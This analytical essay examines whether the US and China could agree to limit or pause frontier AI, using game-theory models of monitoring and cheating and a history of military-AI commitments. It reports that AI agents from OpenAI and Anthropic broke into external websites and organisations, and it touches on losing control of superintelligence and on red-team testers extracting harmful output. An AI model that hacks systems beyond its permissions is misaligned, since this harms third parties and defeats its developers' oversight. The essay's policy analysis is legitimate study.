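AI is unusual mainly because its danger is shared. A state rarely suffers when its rival's weapons fail, but Rendall and colleagues argue that no state would benefit if a rival lost control of a superintelligence, because it could harm everyone. If they are right, a government benefits from its rival's caution whatever the military balance, and racing is a serious risk even for the winner. They accept that researchers disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

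Few countries would have to agree, because the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Two governments can negotiate and watch each other more easily than twenty can, although Finke worries that an outsider might buy enough chips to catch up.

The supply of advanced chips is also concentrated, with a large share coming from Taiwan. Some researchers therefore want to control chips much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty controls uranium and plutonium. Hatz notes two weaknesses in this comparison. Chips are harder to detect than these materials because they are not radioactive, and anyone who obtains the file containing a trained model can copy it, so inspecting chips would not help recover a leaked model.

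The nuclear analogy has other limits. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first nuclear weapons. AI may also change substantially while diplomats negotiate, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has given governments a common view of the danger.

### What rivals learn about each other

Inspections would show each government how advanced its rival is, which could make a race either safer or more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states racing to deploy a powerful technology that might cause a disaster for all of them. A state that makes its technology safer performs worse in the race. Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead adds more to a state's chance of winning.

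Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are generally less risky when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. In their model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close take more risks because a little extra speed could decide the outcome.

Suppose the leader in an AI race could spend three months on safety tests. It will run them if its rival is twelve months behind and skip them if its rival is one month behind, but it doesn't know which is true and thinks both equally likely. If it would otherwise skip the tests as a precaution, learning how far behind its rival is lowers the chance that it skips them from 100% to 50%. If it would otherwise run them, learning this raises that chance from zero to 50%. Openness therefore helps most when governments would otherwise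 assume that their rivals are close behind.

The laggard's hostility also matters. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable will not use a risky technology before it catches up. A laggard that is both capable and very hostile may use it sooner. Hatz also cites their finding that safety research can increase the danger by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner.

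### How long could a pause last?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a 36-month pause between two rivals, either of which might secretly resume work. Both stop trying to make their AI more capable but continue safety research. In the notation used earlier for the repeated game, each country's payoffs are:

- T = 3.2 if it advances alone
- C = 2.5 if both pause
- R = 1.0 if both race
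- S = 0.6 if it pauses while its rival advances.

Gan builds these payoffs from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and full strategic control is worth another 4. If only one country advances, it expects full control; otherwise each expects half. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The payoff when both pause, C, is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and the payoff for advancing alone, T, is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

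A country that cheats gets T unless its rival finds out within the response window. If the rival does find out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get R. Let w be the length of the window in months and m the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheat. The chance of escaping detection throughout the window is then e^(−mw), and complying is at least as good as cheating when

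2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2

which simplifies to m ≥ 0.383/w. This is the least monitoring that deters cheating.

Monitoring also has an upper bound, because it costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing (C − R). So m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if

w ≥ 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

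Gan calls this the critical window.

The response window is the time the weaker country, the follower, would need to catch up with the paused leader. Gan starts with a follower six months behind and assumes it would need twelve months to catch up. The follower slows down as it gets closer because it advances mainly by picking up the leader's ideas, and fewer of them are left.

During the pause neither country's AI becomes more capable, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles the speed of research every year. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 has the same distance to cover as in month 0, but does research four times as fast.

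| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Most each country will pay | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and the pause cannot hold after that, although the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last to month 31.8, by which point too little of the pause remains for a cheat to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the last workable month falls from 18.9 to 10.9.

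Stopping chip installation as well would keep the window at twelve months, but it would make restraint more expensive because the same chips serve paying customers.

The monitoring in this model is also weak. At the start, the least monitoring that deters cheating would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to deter cheating because a country would gain little from it. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from the agreement on monitoring, the chance would be slightly less than half. A cautious government might well refuse a deal on those terms.

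### Why near-equals find it harder

A follower with as much computing power as the leader would not depend on the leader's ideas. Gan calculates that such a follower, starting six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. That is shorter than the critical window, so the pause could not begin unless monitoring became cheaper.

If the two countries are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so the pause can work only if a small lead is not decisive. If a six-month lead would be decisive, no agreement is possible, but if a country needs a twelve-month lead for a decisive advantage, the pause can hold until month 12.4.

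The seven-month American lead is close to the six months Gan assumes, but Gan's model may still underestimate China. It limits the follower's own research to what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would support. China almost certainly has more computing power than that, which would shorten the window.

An unequal agreement is easier to enforce but harder for the follower to accept. According to a study that Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The same study argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Gan's model shows part of this difficulty, because the follower gains less from the pause if the leader expects 55 percent of strategic control in a race instead of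 half. The last workable month then falls to 10.8.

Gan's dates come from illustrative inputs and are not forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. Gan also assumes that a follower wins something important merely by overtaking a paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain nothing by cheating.

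A more serious omission is the security risk of transparency, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources such as staff and equipment. Doubling that cost rules out the pause, so even a moderate fear of what inspectors might learn could rule it out too.

### Which kind of value makes a pause harder?

In Gan's model, the source of AI's value matters more than the amount, but people who say that AI is too valuable to limit usually treat its value as a single quantity. The table below shows the results of the model's formulas when one input is changed at a time. Only the top row is Gan's own result.

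| What changes | C | T | R | S | Critical window (months) | Last month the pause can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Survival is worth 2, not 1 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 4.3 | About 31 |
| Control is worth 10, not 4 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 8.7 | About 12 |
| Control is worth 40, not 4 | 18.7 | 32.0 | 11.8 | 0.6 | 4.2 | About 32 |
| Pausing costs 0.7, not 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 21.3 | Never |

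Income lost through the pause does the most to prevent an agreement. In Gan's baseline, a pause saves money because development costs more than waiting, which is a generous assumption if companies expect large profits from better models. Once pausing costs more than about 0.44, no agreement is possible at this price of monitoring.

A bigger strategic prize makes cheating more tempting, but it also gives both countries more to lose in a race that has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. When control is worth 10, the temptation matters more. When it is worth 40, the gain from cooperation is so large that both countries would pay for much more monitoring, and the pause lasts longer than in the baseline. A high value alone does not make a limit impossible because, as in the repeated game, the outcome depends on how large the temptation is relative to the gain from the agreement.

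Fear of catastrophe does not always help sustain a pause either. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a race from the start has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 40 percent in the baseline payoffs. At 80 percent, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to restart is not believable. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race safe enough, and the pause can then hold until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race has a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain too little from pausing to justify more than a few days of monitoring.

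### Proposals that change the incentives

Monitoring that exposes fewer secrets would help most directly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a security processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-proof casing. The processor could confirm how the chip had been used or prevent uses that broke agreed rules. If it worked, inspectors would need to see less of a rival's software and data centres, which would reduce the loss of secrecy that Gan leaves out.

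The objection is that each side would suspect the other of building in a secret weakness. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of doing this to two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc supply its own processor for every chip, and that the chip lock if the two processors disagree. They also want inspectors in the factories and thorough tests on about one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices past the other checks, these tests would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, but only about a 10 percent chance if there were 100. Training a forbidden model would take many chips, but extracting a powerful model from the protected system might take only one compromised device.

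Governments would also have to register or retire the powerful chips that lack such processors. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Hardware checks therefore look more useful for limiting large training runs for some years than for preventing dangerous AI indefinitely.

A limit is also less of a burden if governments know how it will end. Finke recommends capping training for five years while a new organisation proposes conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or let it lapse.

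The conditions that are easiest to check may be poor measures of the danger. Governments could count AI accidents, for example, but a good record under the cap would not prove that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause accidents deliberately. Tests can also mislead. In a study that Finke cites, hired testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none of them got harmful output on all ten tasks. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. Companies with money at stake would also work hard to meet the wording of any condition, whether or not their systems were safe.

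The four-month notice period that Finke recommends for withdrawal could also be too long. Finke concedes that data centres may become quicker to build, and an outsider might then finish one before the members were free to respond.

Sharing the benefits of AI could make restraint worthwhile for countries that are behind. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", in which members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. In the game-theory notation, the proposal raises C for the weaker members. Critics reply that such a club could make the division between leading countries and the rest permanent, a complaint that many states also make about the nuclear regime. The leaders could also stop sharing once they no longer needed the others' restraint, as happened with the rewards promised to North Korea and Iran.

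Shared safety research might be easier to agree on. Gan estimates that if both countries did the same amount of safety research during the pause, and could verify it, cooperation could last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But according to a study of nuclear safety cooperation that Hatz summarises, sharing more complex technology takes a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

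### Race or restrain?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for racing in 2024. As Rendall and colleagues summarise it, he argued that the United States should compete hard for a healthy lead, part of which it could use to make superintelligence safe. It could also oversee an international safety regime from that position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States reached that position, that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and that the United States might not use its lead for safety at all.

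Gan's results support part of Aschenbrenner's argument. A larger lead gives a country more time to pause. If better security halved the rate at which the leader's ideas reached the follower, the follower would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. Restraint by one country alone can also backfire. In one simulation, limiting monthly risk in the leading country lowered that country's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent when its rival was left out of the calculation. But with the rival racing, the limit raised the worldwide chance of one from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slowed down late in the race, when AI was most dangerous, and the rival caught up.

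But in the same model, an early twelve-month pause by the leader alone lowers the worldwide chance from 80 to 29 percent, and a mutual pause of the same length lowers it to 27 percent. Both figures assume that whoever finishes first can end the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the leader's pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 percent.

The argument that restraint serves a country's self-interest depends on the race being dangerous even for the winner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. It assumes that a country that races faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The winner's advantage, W, ranges from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything).

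A much simpler example shows how these two beliefs interact. Suppose a country that races alone gets 1 if it avoids catastrophe, which happens with probability 1 − p, and that two equal countries that both pause get 1 − W/2 each. Racing against a paused rival then pays only if

W > 2p.

If the risk, p, is 15 percent, a country should break the pause only if the advantage, W, is above 0.3. At 30 percent, W must be above 0.6, and at 50 percent or more, no advantage is large enough. A hawk and a dove can therefore both reason correctly from self-interest and disagree only about W and p.

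If neither side would benefit from racing alone, each will want to stop as long as the other does, so an agreement needs reassurance more than punishment. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds this pattern among competing firms when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits. But when firms cannot reliably see whether their rivals have stopped, the result is a war of attrition, in which each keeps racing in the hope that others will give up first. Poor monitoring can therefore prevent restraint even when every firm prefers it.

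Some officials may also think that losing to a rival would be almost as bad as a catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warn that it could lead governments to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Evidence about the technology would do little to change these officials' minds, because their choice depends on how bad they think defeat would be.

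The two camps also disagree about what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues argue that, at least in public, China neither talks nor behaves as if it were racing to superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. They note that Washington has itself been inconsistent, repeatedly loosening its controls on chip exports. If they are right about China, the United States has more time than advocates of racing assume. But public behaviour is weak evidence about a programme that a government would have good reason to hide, and misjudging China would leave the United States with S, the worst payoff.

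## What governments have accepted and refused on AI

Anyone modeling an AI agreement has to guess how much governments would sacrifice for one. The proposals governments have accepted and refused since 2023 provide some evidence, although most of the commitments were modest. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly proposed a cap on frontier AI.

The last column of the table gives estimates of how much each commitment would require the United States and China to give up, based on what they were already doing or planning. REAIM is a series of summits on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023.

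| Commitment | What it would forbid | Accepted | Refused or absent | Binding? | Can outsiders check it? | Likely price to the leading powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Nothing specific | About 60 states, including the US and China | Israel refused, Russia not invited | No | No | None |
| American declaration on military AI, 2023 | Nothing outright. Asks for testing, legal review and senior oversight | More than 50 states | China, Russia | No | Hardly | None for the US |
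| Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI, November 2023 | Nothing | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Russia absent | No | No | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Uses that violate human rights, with national security exempt | US, Britain and EU signed | China, Russia | If ratified | Partly | Small |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Leaving nuclear decisions to AI | 61 states, including the US | China | No | No | Small |
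| US-China nuclear statement, November 2024 | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | US, China | Russia not involved | No | No | Almost none |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Running these systems without human control | 118 states | US, Russia, Britain, France and five others | No | No | Small for launch decisions, unclear for warning systems |
| REAIM principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | Nothing outright | 35 of 85 governments attending | US, China | No | Hardly | Small |
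| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Nothing | US, China | Nobody else invited | No | Only by the two governments | Small |
| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | Launching a major military operation without a human | US and China, according to Bessent | Nobody else invited | No | No | Probably none |
| Talks on a binding autonomous weapons protocol, November 2026 | Weapons that humans cannot control or that target people | More than 95 states | Russia, the US, Israel and others | The protocol would be | With difficulty | High |

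As far as is known, neither Washington nor Beijing has cancelled a project because of a commitment it accepted. This fits the claim that states accept only light limits, but the two governments also refused several commitments that would have required little of them.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not change American policy, because a 2022 review had already committed the United States to keep humans involved in such decisions. China had published nothing similar, but its leaders keep tight political control of their warheads, and there is no public sign that they planned to let software launch them.

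Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which called for human control of nuclear weapons in very similar terms. Since China went on to make that promise, its burden cannot explain the earlier refusal. China may have disliked something else in the blueprint, or preferred to make the promise directly to the United States, from which it could get something in return.

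The 2025 UN vote is harder to interpret. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although they had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

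But the resolution covered more than those decisions. Command systems also collect warnings and carry messages. The Pentagon wants to use AI in nuclear command and control, so this rule might have required a real sacrifice. The nuclear powers may also have objected to the resolution's reference to the total elimination of their weapons. China was not among the nine states that voted against the resolution.

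The United States endorsed the REAIM documents in The Hague and Seoul but not the one in A Coruña. The A Coruña document's recommendations on human responsibility, testing and training were similar to those in the 2023 US declaration, and the most obvious change since then was a new president.

### A channel for accidents

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gives an example of such an incident from the researcher Christopher LaRoche, in which AI agents from one country get into the other's infrastructure. The first country's government would then need a way to show that this was not a deliberate attack. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data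 portal.

A channel like this benefits both sides and restricts neither, though using it might mean admitting an embarrassing accident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve the talks (AFP report, quoted in The Straits Times). Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

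### The autonomous weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty whose members banned blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

By 2018, most of the states in the talks on autonomous weapons wanted to negotiate a new treaty. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed negotiations and said they wanted to explore the weapons' possible benefits. All of them except Australia were among the states most involved in developing such weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Majority call for a new ban treaty* (2018). Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that Russia, the United States, India and Israel did the most to prevent negotiations at the 2021 review conference.

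Campaigners then suggested negotiating elsewhere, as governments had done for landmines. Diplomats quoted in Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) warned that a ban would be of little use if the states that joined it did not make the weapons. This would be an extreme form of the selection effect, since every member would comply but the ban might not change any state's behavior.

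Supporters also went to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In a 2023 committee vote on a resolution about lethal autonomous weapons, Russia voted against it, arguing that it undermined the Geneva talks, and China abstained (United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). The following year, 166 states voted for a second resolution and three voted against it. But Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) explains that the second resolution contained no mandate to negotiate a treaty because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed one.

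In 2026 the expert group in Geneva agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that, at one of the group's meetings, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a human check AI-chosen targets before a strike. The deletion is unusually direct evidence of which rule they found burdensome. Two months later, the Shenzhen understanding required human involvement only in major operations.

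The review conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines (KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026)). Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other delegations continued informally. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026)).

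Reports differ on whether France and Germany support new binding rules. On the opening day of the talks, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) listed them among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying a Guardian report, puts them among the opponents of a new binding law. According to Stanciuc, France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Their positions may have been between the two camps or softened during the week.

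The delegates reached a compromise on 21 November. The experts will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and in 2028 will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The mandate uses the word "elaborate" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". Binding rules remain possible, but any member can still block them in 2028.

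Opponents argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient. These laws apply to autonomous weapons, but they don't specify how much control a person must have over each attack. Evidence from before the conference also suggests that binding rules would be a real sacrifice for the United States. The Pentagon had requested about $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, and it set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, a month before the talks. A protocol might have allowed some of these systems, but American officials could not know which.

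Ukraine, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one, according to Antena 3. Ukraine's position is surprising because it depends heavily on drones against a much larger army, but supporting binding rules committed it to nothing, since everyone expected Russia to block them. The opposition of Britain, Japan and South Korea is better evidence of what governments want, because they could have kept quiet and let Russia take the blame.

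China's support for a ban also depends on how it defines an autonomous weapon. In 2018 it proposed a definition that covered only weapons that nobody could stop once launched and that could learn to exceed their instructions, among other conditions. Few armies would want such weapons, and China wanted to ban only their use, not their development. Its version of a ban would therefore probably require little of its armed forces.

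### Limits on the other side

The United States has done more to restrict China's AI than its own. It has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026, as the Geneva conference opened, it announced tighter controls that also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. In Shenzhen that week, Trump rejected global regulation and called AI "almost completely good", VOA reports.

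Chip controls cost American companies sales in one of their largest markets. That Washington is willing to impose this loss suggests that it values its lead highly and would find a cap on its own AI a heavy burden. But it does not put the lead above everything else, since it still lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, under licence. Bessent said that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times.

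China's official position is more favourable to international rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for cooperation through the United Nations and urged caution in military uses, and in 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. The 2023 initiative also opposed technological barriers and unilateral restrictions on supply, so rules on China's terms would weaken the American chip controls. The Chinese armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA. China may sincerely want rules, but it gives up nothing by asking for them while Washington refuses them.

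AI companies have had a similar experience. In February 2026 Anthropic, a leading American developer, dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models after further incidents, the Associated Press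 reported. Accidents thus led both companies to accept pauses, though Anthropic had recently declined to promise them unless it had a significant lead. The companies may also have been protecting themselves against lawsuits and regulators, which governments have less reason to fear, and a pause of a few weeks is much easier to accept than one of several years.

### Was price the reason?

Binding rules on autonomous weapons would have required military sacrifices from the United States, which explains its refusal fairly well. But the rules it refused in Geneva would have been binding, more precise and more burdensome than its promises to China, so the refusal alone doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

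Perhaps governments refused because nobody could check whether others were complying. Verification should matter only for rules that require a sacrifice, because a government that gives up nothing loses little if its rival cheats. This could explain why the United States and China made promises to each other that were almost impossible to check. For rules that do require a sacrifice, Vaynman and Volpe's forecast about AI may prove correct. But the ban on blinding lasers has no inspections either, and many of the same states accepted it. No opponent in Geneva is known to have offered to accept binding rules if they were made verifiable.

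Distrust is a better explanation for some countries. South Korea would have to obey a protocol that North Korea, which is outside the convention, could ignore. In such a case, distrust is hard to separate from concern about what a country would lose by accepting the limit, since it could be caught without a weapon that its enemy has. Distrust does not explain why the United States and China promised each other things that they would not endorse in larger groups. They may prefer bilateral promises because smaller states cannot add terms or press for more.

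Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is. If Trump really thinks AI is almost entirely good, he will see little to gain from limiting it, and even a small sacrifice will look too large. This could explain why his government refused the principles in A Coruña when Biden's had supported similar ones. The summer's accidents were a partial test of this explanation, because they made the danger more visible without making AI less useful. Afterwards Washington agreed to the incident channel but still opposed binding rules. The accidents may have been too small to change its view of the danger, or it may have cared more about what it would have to give up.

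The claim that states escape burdensome limits therefore has some support here, mostly from the autonomous weapons talks. It does not explain why states refused non-binding texts, which the change of president and a dislike of multilateral rules seem to explain better. A binding treaty that only required a human to authorise any use of nuclear weapons would help to show which explanation is right, because it would demand almost nothing that the United States and China have not already promised. If they signed it, the burden of earlier proposals was probably the obstacle, and if they refused, they probably object to being bound at all.

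### Why nobody can judge compliance yet

The Shenzhen understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA. As Bessent described it, no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, but he did not define "major" or "involved".

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war in 2026, according to Antena 3. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, though many officers work at once and planners choose some targets weeks ahead. A president ordered the war, so the operation would have satisfied Bessent's wording even if software had picked every target and no one had checked them. To check compliance with a rule that a person must examine each target, investigators would have needed to know who approved each strike, what that person saw and how long they took. Armed forces keep such records secret.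 Liao also warns that commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

Even perfect records would show only that the two governments had complied with the understanding. A change in plans would be evidence that it had an effect, for example if a government cancelled a project or began requiring human approval where none was needed before. The US Army made such a change in 1995 when it cancelled its rifle-mounted laser. Neither the United States nor China has announced one since Shenzhen.
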